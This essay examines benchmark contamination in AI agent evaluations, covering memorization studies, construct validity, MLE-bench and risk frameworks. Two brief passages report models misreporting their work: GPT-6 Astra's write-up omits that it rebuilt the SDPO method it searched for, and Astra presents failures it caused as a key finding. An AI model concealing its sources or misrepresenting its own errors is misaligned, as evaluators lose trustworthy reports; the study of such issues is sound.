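This definition has a problem when several documents contain the same information. Suppose ten bloggers retold the winning write-up, and reading any one of the 11 accounts gives a model the whole benefit. Removing any single account then changes nothing, so by this measure none of them has any effect, although removing all 11 would lower the model's score by 0.15.

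Training on random subsets only partly solves this problem. If each document has a 0.25 probability of being included in a subset, a subset without the original has a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of also lacking all ten retellings. The estimated effect of the original would be 0.15 × 0.056, or about 0.008.

Real text shows the same pattern. Among documents with at least one near-copy in their collection, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-copies and counterfactual memorization. This suited their aim of ignoring widely repeated text, but it is a problem for a benchmark, because test answers can be widely repeated too. If 50 websites posted the wrist competition's test labels, each page would have almost no effect by itself, yet an agent that used the labels would still be cheating.

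Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how misleading the single-document score can be. They trained 1,000 versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, while others had four near-copies that differed by a single token. Training on a record lowered the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on that record by an average of 1.41 if it was unique, but only 0.50 if it had near-copies.

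Yet the models reproduced answers that had near-copies much more closely than unique answers, with scores of 0.363 and 0.070 for similarity to the original text. Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the influence of every training document on the target. For a unique record, the most influential document had about nine times the influence of the next. For a record with near-copies, the ratio was only 1.3, which suggests that the model was learning the same thing from several documents.

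### Which documents to remove

An experimenter can avoid this problem by removing the whole group of related documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a sample of questions, they deleted every document that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. They then retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters.

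Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so accuracy there had little room to fall. This is good evidence that removing documents as a group can reveal effects that removing them one at a time would miss.

The method was crude, though. It deleted about 30% of the training text, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. When the team checked a sample of matched documents by hand, only about 60% contained anything relevant to the question.

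Deleting only exact matches, by contrast, removes too little. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) looked for 50-token passages that their model could finish correctly when given the first 25 tokens. After they deleted every exact occurrence of these passages and retrained the model from scratch, it could still finish about 40% of them. Deleting anything that shared a shorter run of tokens with a passage cut this to about 1%. Deleting only exact matches had left near-copies and fragments of the passages in the training data, and some passages followed patterns, such as counting, that the model could continue without having seen them.

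Research methods spread further than passages of text. After the wrist competition, other papers might adopt the winners' cropping method, a software library might make it the default, and a new textbook might recommend it. An evaluator could reasonably remove only the winners' write-up, to measure what it adds to the rest of the literature, or also remove everything derived from it, to measure how well the agent would do if nobody had published the method. The two results may be very different.

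*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes the widest removal as a test of whether models can make scientific discoveries, though Yang ran no experiments. The experimenter picks a known result and makes a model forget it along with its "forget-closure", which consists of every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate results that imply it, and any chain of reasoning that leads to it. The model must then rederive the result from a permitted set of basic tools. For example, it might have to reinvent a well-known algorithm for searching text after forgetting all explanations of it and code for it.

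Success in such a test would be impressive, but failure would be hard to interpret. The closure of "crop each image to the joint" might include ordinary techniques for locating an object in a picture, and an agent without them might miss the winners' idea simply because it had lost part of its general training.

If the experimenter removes too much general knowledge, the agent should also do worse on the sibling tasks, elbows and ankles, and subtracting that loss leaves the part specific to wrists. The 0.03 is therefore less sensitive to the choice of documents than the 0.15. The correction fails if the experimenter removes so much that the agent wins no medals on any task.

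Documents can also depend on one another. Suppose an agent can learn from the write-up that hospital 7 missed many fractures, and from a separate forum post how to tell which images came from hospital 7. The agent needs both to gain the 0.03. Removing either document loses the whole gain, so their separate effects add up to 0.06, which is too large. Because the sum is too small for retellings, adding separate effects is unreliable in either case, and measuring a group's total effect requires removing all its documents together.

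### The cost of retraining

Zhang and colleagues could train 400 models per collection because each had only about 112 million parameters. Training a leading model hundreds of times to study a Kaggle write-up would be impractical.

Testing the agents also takes a lot of compute. The 0.03 in the worked example comes from four medal rates, each of which has sampling error. For 0.03 to be twice its standard error, an evaluator would need about 3,700 attempts for each rate. At 24 hours per attempt, that is roughly 40 years of GPU time for one write-up, without accounting for chance differences between training runs. Detecting the full loss of 0.15 on the wrist competition would take only about 76 attempts with each of the two models. Measuring the combined effect of all winning write-ups across a whole benchmark is therefore more realistic than measuring the effect of each one separately.

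Using smaller models could reduce the compute needed for training. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that changes in training data generally affect the predictions of small and large language models in similar ways. A developer might therefore use small models to find out which documents affect a large model's predictions.

This works less well when the score comes from an agent. A small model might win no medals with or without the write-up, so the write-up's measured effect would be zero even if it would help a larger model a lot. The developer could instead measure how likely the small model is to suggest cropping when given a description of the competition. That would show whether the model had learned the idea, but not how much the idea would help a capable agent.

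Another way to save compute is to share one training run between several experiments, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) does. One of its experiments repeated Liu and colleagues' test by deleting 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. One experiment could, however, affect the results of another.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train only two models, on opposite halves of the same data. For each token in a record, they subtract the log-probability under the model that did not see the record from the log-probability under the one that did. Anything both models learned cancels out, leaving what is specific to the record. They designed this method to find private information in fine-tuned models. To apply it to the wrist competition, a developer would have to put the write-up and all its retellings in the same half. If they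 were split at random, both models would learn the winning method, and it would cancel out as if it were general knowledge.

A developer could also try to make the existing model forget the documents, as Yang proposes, but current unlearning methods are unreliable. In studies that Yang reviews, a little extra training or careful prompting often brought the supposedly forgotten material back, and models could sometimes reconstruct it from related knowledge. If an agent had only partly forgotten the write-up, it would do too well when tested without it, and the measured effect of the write-up would be too small. Unlearning that damaged the model's other abilities would make the measured effect too large.

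### Adding copies of a test on purpose

Inserting test items is easier than removing them, because the experimenter knows which items went in and how often. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) added half of a labelled test set to a model's pretraining text and then compared its performance on the two halves.

A model can remember labels without using them. In one case, a model was 15 percentage points better at filling in labels it had seen, but after fine-tuning, having seen them improved its score on the task itself by less than one point. Evidence that a model remembers a solution therefore doesn't by itself show that its score is inflated.

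Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, extended this approach to tests where the model must write a full solution. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, adding from 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training data. MATH is a collection of competition maths problems, and its test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens. One copy made up about 0.02% of the largest model's training data, and 100 copies made up about 2%.

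One copy had a clear effect on the models' loss. The team fitted a curve to the clean models' results to predict how far test loss would fall with more computing power. The curve levelled off at 3.594, an estimate of the lowest loss that any amount of training on the clean data could reach. Almost all the models that had seen a single copy got below it. The estimate is extrapolated a long way from a few small models, but the result suggests that even one copy has a strong effect.

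The share of problems solved stayed close to the level of the clean models up to about 10 copies and jumped at around 100. So the counterfactual effect of one copy is large if M measures the loss, but negligible if M measures correct answers, which are what matter for a benchmark.

The gains also did not generalise. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models solved almost none, like the clean ones. In the terms of the worked example, the entire gain was specific to the target, and ConStat would detect it using its simplest reference benchmark, the same questions in new words.

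Long solutions were harder to memorize because a model reciting one has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 400-token solution 1.8% of the time.

In practice the chance of an error changes along the way, because each correct token gives the model more of the memorized text to continue from. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the token at position t usually followed

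L(t) ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

where E is the loss that remains however long the text gets, A is the size of the part that shrinks, and α is how quickly it shrinks. If E is clearly above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the errors die away so fast that the model can recite solutions of almost any length. The models reached this stage only after seeing many copies.

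Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, made recitation much harder. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of its accuracy on solutions of 400 tokens, when the temperature was raised from 0 to 1.

A winning Kaggle program can easily be thousands of tokens long, so models like these would be unlikely to recite one after seeing it a few times. But errors matter less for an agent than on a maths test, because the agent can run a half-remembered program, read the error message and fix the line. And a strategy such as cropping to the joint takes only a few words to state.

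The models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger ones benefited more from the same number of copies. The experiment therefore supports the idea that verbatim recall needs repetition, but the figure of 100 copies probably won't hold for leading models.

### Spiking the training data

Developers can also add test questions to the training data of a model they intend to release, and use them to correct its scores. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a few questions at random and recording which ones were added. The developer compares the model's behaviour on these questions with its behaviour on questions it hasn't seen, and uses the difference to estimate how likely the model is to have memorized any other question. The developer also estimates the chance that the model would have answered that question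 correctly without memorizing it, based on how another language model does on the same question.

The correction combines the probability that the model memorized a question with the probability that it would have answered correctly otherwise. If these are 80% and 30%, a correct answer counts as 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 of a correct answer.

The team tested the method on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair were trained identically, except that one was also trained on test questions. The clean model's score shows what the other would have scored without contamination. The table gives typical errors, in percentage points, on samples from MMLU in which 30% of the questions were contaminated.

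| Copies of each contaminated question | Error without correction | Error with the combined correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| 64 or 256, easy questions only | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 64 or 256, hard questions only | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well for repeated questions when contamination is random. When only hard questions are contaminated, about half of the error remains. When only easy ones are, the correction makes the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway and its score needed almost no adjustment. The correction also doesn't help with questions copied only once, which are hard to detect but have little effect on the score. As few as ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate the estimate of memorization, but predicting what the model would have answered without contamination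 took several hundred.

The experiments cover only exact copies, so they don't show whether the method could handle a strategy a model learned from a blog. Wei and colleagues also assume that any improvement the inserted questions cause on other questions is part of generalisation, and they don't correct for it.

This assumption is helpful for research tasks. A developer could organise a set of new competitions, write up good solutions to all of them, and put a random half of the write-ups in the training data. General advice in those write-ups would help the agent on every competition, including those whose write-ups it hadn't seen, so the difference between the two halves would exclude most of that general gain and estimate the gain specific to each task, such as the 0.03 for the wrist competition. This would take one training run but many attempts. It can't be done for the existing MLE-bench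 competitions, because their write-ups are already public and nobody assigned them to models at random.

### Allowing for what is predictable anyway

The cheapest proposal needs no training at all. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, start from the fact that a model may complete a training passage correctly just because the ending is common. After "The murder was committed by", it may well write "John Doe" without remembering any particular document. They split a passage into a beginning p and an ending s, and calculate

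P(s | p) / P(s)

The ratio divides the probability that the model gives to a passage's ending after its real beginning by the average probability it gives to the same ending after thousands of random beginnings from the training data. A passage counts as memorized only if this ratio is high and the model is also reasonably likely to produce the ending. A sentence ending in the place name Saginaw Bay had a ratio of 2.9, while a line of data ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone" had a ratio of 4,052.

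In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under an older definition, which uses only the ratio's numerator, failed the new test. To compare the ratio with counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model without each of 50 passages in turn. The correlation was 0.71, which is good enough for a rough ranking but not for estimating the size of an effect. The method also needs a threshold for each model, and the team has tested it only on models without further training as assistants.

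An evaluator could similarly divide how often an agent takes a step on the target task by how often it takes the same step on other tasks. The ratio would be high for the winners' unusual learning rate of 0.00023 if the agent often chose it for the wrist competition and hardly ever for other tasks. For the default of 0.001, the ratio would be near 1.

The ratio is less informative about strategies, because a good agent should adapt its strategy to the task. Suppose an agent crops the images in 60% of its attempts at the wrist competition and 20% of its attempts at other image competitions. It may have remembered the write-up, or it may have noticed that the joint fills only a small part of each X-ray. Training the model without the write-up and its retellings would distinguish these explanations, because an agent that had worked out the trick for itself would still crop at about the same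 rate.

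## Does the answer depend on what the evaluation is meant to show?

Suppose retraining proved that an agent learned from the winners' write-up to crop wrist X-rays. A hospital that wants an agent to build ordinary image classifiers might not mind, since the agent would bring the same knowledge to the hospital's own project. But a laboratory that wants to know whether the agent can invent methods would have to discount the same score.

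### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before ML researchers did. Intelligence can't be measured directly, so a tester has to infer it from test answers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held in 1955 that a test needs "construct validation" whenever people interpret it as a measure of something that can't be measured directly. For AI, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

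Bean and colleagues' 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and that only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured it. Bean and colleagues judge the maths benchmark GSM8K generally valid for school-level maths questions, but ask for more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

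*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a broad background concept, an exact version of that concept, the test itself and the individual measurements. ML researchers often skip defining the exact version. For MLE-bench, the background concept might be "skill at ML engineering", the test is 75 competitions with a grader, and each measurement is a medal or no medal. The exact version might be "wins medals within 24 hours in competitions whose solutions it has not read". If the definition did not require that the solutions be unread, a remembered write-up would not be a problem.

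Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The scores of a set of models support a conclusion only together with further assumptions. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test, because each interpretation needs its own assumptions. Contamination is one way an assumption can fail, so it can invalidate one conclusion drawn from the scores without affecting another.

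The simplest conclusion to draw from an evaluation is that the model will do about as well on new cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this conclusion: the test data are independent of the model, the test cases are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. They add that weaker conditions may be enough. For example, some dependence between the model and the test data is tolerable if the error margins are wider.

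In the wrist competition, these conditions apply to both the network and the agent that trains it. The network is tested on 2,000 images. If the agent never used their labels, the network's score is a fair estimate of how well it would read new wrist X-rays from the same hospitals, even if the agent reproduced the winning program from memory. In that case the estimate would be slightly optimistic, because the winners tuned their program on public data that included these images. The agent, however, is tested on competitions. Its results show how it would do in new competitions only if it is independent of the old ones, and an agent that has read the write-up isn't. The sampling condition is also doubtful for the agent, because MLE-bench uses 75 selected competitions rather than a random sample.

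*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that date back to Cronbach and Meehl. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. An evaluator could compare agents' medal rates with their scores on unpublished engineering tasks and on a quiz about old Kaggle solutions. If medal rates tracked quiz scores much more closely than engineering scores, recall would be the more likely explanation for the medals. The comparison requires agents of similar overall strength, because the largest models tend to do well on everything.

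### Five conclusions from one score

People might draw any of five conclusions from a good score: the agent can do routine ML engineering now, it can replicate new papers, it can find new methods, it will speed up research at the frontier of AI, or model A is better than model B. For the conclusion about replication, suppose the winners' paper has become a replication task. In the table below, "misleads" means using the knowledge would make the score poor evidence for that conclusion, and "fair" means it wouldn't.

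| What the agent knows | Does routine engineering | Replicates new papers | Finds new methods | Will speed up frontier research | Model A beats model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test labels | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads |
| The winning code | Mostly misleads | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads |
| The winning write-up | Mixed | Fair | Misleads | Mixed | Mixed |
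| Lessons from earlier related competitions | Fair | Fair | Mixed | Fair | Fair |
| Textbook practice | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

The verdicts on test labels and textbook practice are the same whatever the evaluation is meant to show. The verdicts differ only on the three kinds of knowledge in between.

### Routine engineering and replication

An employer who uses the agent also benefits from what it remembers. Bean and colleagues observe that for many abilities the process behind an answer matters as much as the answer, so remembering even part of the answer, or something closely related, can undermine the result. The process matters less in routine work, where the employer wants a good fracture detector and doesn't care whether the agent worked out the idea of cropping for itself.

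The score misleads only where the agent used something that won't exist for the employer's task. The agent won't have a write-up identifying which of the employer's clinics labels its images carelessly, so the tip about the hospital inflates the score, but the advice to crop doesn't. The same division applied in the worked removal example, where most of the write-up's benefit carried over to elbows and ankles. The winning code carries over less well than the write-up. An employer could reuse the parts that load and augment images, but the winners tuned the settings to one collection of X-rays, and an agent that can only reproduce the code hasn't shown that it can adapt it.

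Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a way to separate knowledge from familiarity in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales. Five scales measure how much knowledge of various fields a question demands. Another, atypicality, measures how unusual the question is, because a model may answer a common one correctly just by having memorized it. This treats knowledge as part of the ability being tested and familiarity as a distortion to allow for. In the wrist competition, the agent would get credit for knowing about medical images, but its result would be discounted if it had met this competition before. However, the rating describes the question, not any particular model's training data, so it can't show whether an agent has read the write-up.

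For replication, training on the write-up is fair because the agent is given the paper, which already describes the method, so remembering cropping tells it nothing new. The write-up gives a small unfair advantage if bloggers have since corrected mistakes in the paper, because a new paper has no such corrections. Training on the winning code makes the result much more misleading, because the conclusion is about new papers, and no model can have trained on code that has only just been released.

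This conclusion also goes out of date the fastest. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) proposes that every result should state the conditions it applies to and an expiry date, after which it counts as "uncertain, not disproved". The paper suggests an expiry period of months for a controlled study. For PaperBench, it would be more useful to tie expiry to each model's training cutoff than to a calendar date. A score for a model trained before the authors' code appeared can stay informative about that model for years, but the same test may be of little use for a model trained the following month.

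### New methods

If an evaluation is meant to show that an agent can find new methods, remembering the winning write-up is as bad as remembering the labels, because the agent would get credit for other people's idea. A recent experiment shows that this can completely change what a result means.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Each agent must invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compares the result with the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's technique, apparently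 copied from older methods it had learned, achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading and 15% after an adjustment for slower training.

The newer models that came out before Epoch finished its write-up had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO. Astra's write-up never mentioned SDPO, but the agent had searched the starting code for that name. The result is worthless as a test of invention, and Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memory. The test still gives evidence about how well models can implement a known method. Astra fell short of the original paper's gains, Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. Knowing the answer should have made the task easier, so these failures are better evidence of weak execution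 than failures by models that had never heard of SDPO.

This evidence comes from one target paper and a few runs, but the reasoning applies more widely. When a model has already seen the paper, success is harder to interpret because it could come from recall, while failure is easier to interpret because lack of exposure can't explain it.

The cell for earlier competitions is the contested one in this column. Suppose an agent has read that cropping helps on hand X-rays and tries it on wrist X-rays. Most new methods adapt older ones, so a rule that excluded all such borrowing would leave almost nothing to call new. Yet Owen and Bye did not count Sol's reworking of earlier techniques as a useful innovation, and few radiologists would call cropping wrist X-rays a discovery if someone had already done it with hands. The answer depends on how much a method must differ from earlier ones to count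 as new, which the evaluator has to specify.

Developers seldom check whether the method already exists, which is the minimum. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that only 38% had any reported way of verifying that their results were new. Their coders agreed less about this item than about whether the code was public, so the figure is approximate.

### Faster research at the frontier

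Contamination matters less for the claim that an agent will speed up frontier research, because even a clean Kaggle score would be weak evidence for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that several inferences are needed even in a simpler case, the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. Researchers must first use ImageNet scores to infer performance on new images of the same kind, then performance on other sets of images, and finally the field's progress in image classification generally. Getting from a Kaggle score on fractures to a claim about frontier research takes at least as many inferences, and the last ones generalize much further.

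Testing models on real work reveals some of the abilities they lack. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do and marked the results by the standard they expect of employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

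A month later, a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Whether this is a fault again depends on the conclusion drawn from the evaluation. Reusing ideas is normal in routine engineering, and an assistant that does it well could save a researcher many hours. But the reuse counts against the claim that the models can supply new directions themselves.

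A percentage score doesn't show how close a model is to this goal. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same objection to agent benchmarks in general, arguing that a score of 82% doesn't show that an agent has 82% of the intended ability. Measurement may not get easier as models improve, either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

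The write-up gets a mixed verdict in this column because frontier researchers benefit from knowing the literature, including why a trick worked. But frontier problems have no winning write-up yet, so a score that depends on one overstates how much an agent could help with them.

### Comparing two models

A comparison between two models can still be valid if contamination affects both about equally. But models rarely have the same training data, and a small difference can reverse a close result. Suppose model B was trained on the winning write-up and has the medal chances from the worked example, 0.40 on wrists and 0.35 on sibling tasks. Model A was not trained on it and has chances of 0.38 and 0.36. B then leads on the benchmark even though A does better on new competitions. Without the 0.03 that B gains from the tip about the hospital, its chance on wrists would be 0.37, just below A's.

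Correcting for everything B learned from the write-up would be a mistake if the aim is to choose a model to use. It would cut B's score to 0.25 and make A look far better, although the two are nearly equal on new work. The same correction would be right for someone comparing the methods used to build the two models, who would want to know how the models would perform if both had read the same material.

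A claim that one model is better also has to specify what it is better at. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Hong found that Astra scored 17 percentage points lower on Epoch's own tasks. Contamination could cause such a gap, but so could a difference between the skills the index covers and those the tasks require.

### Scores in risk frameworks

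MLE-bench and PaperBench both propose their benchmarks as measures for the frameworks that AI companies use to define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's system cards list both under "AI Self-Improvement", which concerns faster research at the frontier, but the benchmarks more directly measure engineering and replication.

Here it matters a great deal whether a score is too high or too low. If recall inflates the score, a company may adopt safeguards too early, which wastes money and time. If the company sees signs of recall and lowers the score too far, it may conclude that a capable model is harmless. A company that subtracted the whole effect of the write-up, taking the wrist agent from 0.40 to 0.25, would be assessing an agent nobody will use, because the agent that works in the company's own laboratory will still have read the write-up.

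A low score is therefore reassuring even on a contaminated benchmark, and in one respect more so, since the model failed despite having seen the solutions. But it is reassuring only about what the benchmark measures, and only for the scaffold used. A company that tested GPT-4o on MLE-bench with only a weak scaffold would have drawn the wrong conclusion for reasons unrelated to memory. If an agent instead wins many medals, the company can tell whether it could also speed up new research only by testing it on tasks it can't have seen.

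### The case for unseen tasks

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, would reject most of the distinctions in the table. They argue that the generalisation that matters for generative AI models is success at tasks entirely new to the model, and that once a model knows the answer to a problem, that problem and very similar ones are compromised as tests. They would treat any evaluation as leaked once its test data is posted online or sent to a model over the internet, so they would regard every published, fixed benchmark, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, as effectively invalid.

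The Kaggle team has good reasons for being so strict. Every major language model they tested showed detailed knowledge of the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets. An outsider usually can't determine whether a particular score came from labels, code or general advice, so a simple rule may be safer than one that requires telling them apart. As a replacement, the team recommends a continuous supply of new competitions in which all entrants face a task at the same time. In the Konwinski Prize, for example, entrants submit models that stay frozen for three months and are then tested on software problems reported during that time. Kaggle runs such competitions and would gain from the proposal, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

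The table offers some support for this position. A new competition on elbow fractures, launched after a model's training ended, would have no labels, winning code or write-up for the model to remember. The model could still use textbook practice and lessons from related competitions. Fresh tasks therefore remove nearly all the knowledge that would make a result misleading without taking away much that is fair to use, and nobody has to inspect the training data.

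But this works because the elbow task is only partly new. Sculley and colleagues ask that no test be too similar to anything the model has seen, but they leave open what counts as similar and how much similarity is too much. On a strict reading, the elbow competition is too similar to the wrist competition to use. A narrow test of novelty also doesn't suit every conclusion. Suppose 70% of an employer's projects resemble published competitions, and the agent succeeds at half of those and a fifth of the rest. Its overall success rate is 41% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2), but its success rate on a test made up only of unfamiliar projects would be 20%.

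Novelty isn't sufficient either. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores and solves unfamiliar environments. The same model could not fully solve InnovationEval even with a memory of the method. New competitions can also leak. Sculley and colleagues describe two that did. In one on detecting alien radio signals, the files' timestamps gave away the answers. In the other, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found the test data described in a research paper.

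Sculley and colleagues also cite evidence that old tests can stay useful for ranking models. They were surprised that, in earlier studies, image-recognition models ranked in almost the same order on new data as on the heavily reused ImageNet test. Researchers in that field had seen one another's scores for years, but that is much weaker exposure than training on the answers. By contrast, when the four models' leaked quiz questions were marked wrong, the leader fell to last place.

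So fresh tasks are the best evidence for any conclusion about future work, and they are almost essential for the claim about new methods. A published task can still support narrower conclusions, and a failure on it can be more informative than a failure on a fresh one.

### Choosing the claim after the score

If what counts as contamination depends on the conclusion being drawn, a developer could wait for the score and then pick the conclusion that suits it. Suppose a company announces that its agent does original research because it won a medal in the wrist competition. When critics find the winners' write-up in its training data, the company replies that it only meant the agent can do routine engineering, where remembering the advice to crop is fair. In a risk assessment, the same company might have the opposite incentive and could dismiss the medal as recall to argue that the model is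 safe. A fixed rule about which knowledge is forbidden would leave less room for this.

Developers have less room to pick a convenient conclusion than it first appears, since no conclusion excuses using test labels. Even under a fixed rule, they could still choose which benchmarks to report. But the objection is serious for write-ups and for lessons from earlier competitions, and the obvious remedy is to state the claim beforehand. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a procedure from educational testing in which researchers first define the intended conclusion, then list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and restrict the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

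That last step allows the conclusion to be narrowed after the results are in, but not changed in other ways. A company that claimed success at image competitions in general could narrow that claim to medical images. Moving from "finds new methods" to "does routine engineering" makes a different claim, which needs its own conditions and evidence.

For the wrist agent, a usable claim might be: "On new medical-imaging competitions, this agent will win a medal in at least 35% of attempts. It may use anything it learned from earlier competitions, but nothing written about the target task." A critic could test that claim on elbow and ankle competitions, and the company could not later defend it by citing the wrist score.

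An advance statement doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy claim. Unless an outside body records the statement first, the developer can also run the benchmark privately and write the statement afterwards. The statement doesn't bind other people either. Even if a benchmark's builders carefully describe it as a test of engineering, a company can still print the score under a heading about self-improvement. Anyone who uses the score in a new way has to argue that it supports that use.

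## Would the same knowledge be unfair in a human researcher?

Developers often want to claim that an agent matches human experts, and this comparison suggests a defence of remembered solutions, the argument from parity. People who enter Kaggle competitions read papers and study the winning solutions to earlier competitions, and nobody calls their medals contaminated. If this reading is fair preparation for a person, the argument goes, it should be fair for a model too.

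The argument is right about most of what researchers read, since it would be arbitrary to allow human researchers textbook knowledge but deny it to models. But "the same knowledge" can mean three things, and an agent can match people in one sense but not in another.

| Kind of parity | What it requires | How it could fail in the wrist competition |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | The agent and the person may consult the same sources during the task | The person may read other entrants' public code, but the agent may not |
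| Equal exposure | They have read the same material about the target task beforehand | The agent trained on the winners' write-up, which the person has never seen |
| Equal use | They do the same kind of thing with what they have read | Both have read the winning code, but the person remembers only the idea of cropping, while the agent reproduces the program |

### What Kaggle allows its entrants

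Kaggle's rules are mainly about equal access. HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction* reproduces the official rules of one competition to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate. Entrants could use outside data if it was public and every other participant could get it free. Teams could not share code privately, but they could post it on the competition's forum for everyone. They could also use open-source code and automated tools for building models, but they could not label the test data by hand.

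The clauses on data, code and submissions do not limit what an entrant may have read about earlier competitions. Some organisers encourage borrowing. Under the *Code of Conduct & Rules* of ML Marathon, a University of Wisconsin contest hosted on Kaggle, teams are expected to share their solutions and to credit any idea they took from another team, a notebook or a paper.

MLE-bench is stricter than Kaggle about what an agent can use during the task, but more lenient about what it learned beforehand. Its rules forbid agents to look at anyone else's solution, whereas a real entrant could use a public notebook the day it appeared. But an agent may have trained on the winners' write-up, which no rival could have read before the deadline. That write-up would fail Kaggle's equal-access standard for outside data if the standard also applied to write-ups.

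Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, let agents read 12,951 discussions and 15,733 public notebooks from the 75 MLE-bench competitions, all posted before the deadlines. Their own agent, also called CoMind, won medals in 36% of the competitions. Li and colleagues say that agents in this set-up face the same information constraints as human participants. That is true of what an agent can look up, but CoMind runs on o4-mini, a model released after all 75 competitions had closed, so it may also have learned from write-ups that the contestants never had.

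### Contestants from an earlier year

MLE-bench awards medals as if the agent had competed alongside the original contestants. Chan and colleagues concede that agents have newer tools and knowledge than those contestants had. They note that o1-preview averaged seven gold medals, two more than Kaggle requires for its Grandmaster title, but they give the newer technology as one reason to treat this comparison with caution.

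Newer technology can distort the comparison without any contamination. Suppose that better pretrained image networks have since raised the standard approach to the wrist competition from 0.930 to 0.947, just above the 0.945 that won bronze. An agent that has never read about the competition can now win bronze with routine work. The new networks would help just as much with elbows and ankles, so the agent's score is a fair guide to its ability. But the medal is misleading, since it suggests the agent would be in the top 10% of human entrants, when most competent engineers could now win it too.

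The remedy is to have engineers attempt the old competition with today's tools. Chan and colleagues instead rated each competition by how long an experienced engineer would now need to produce a sensible solution. A competition counts as low in complexity if this would take less than two hours, excluding model training. These ratings help separate easy competitions from hard ones, but the medal thresholds are still based on the original contestants' results.

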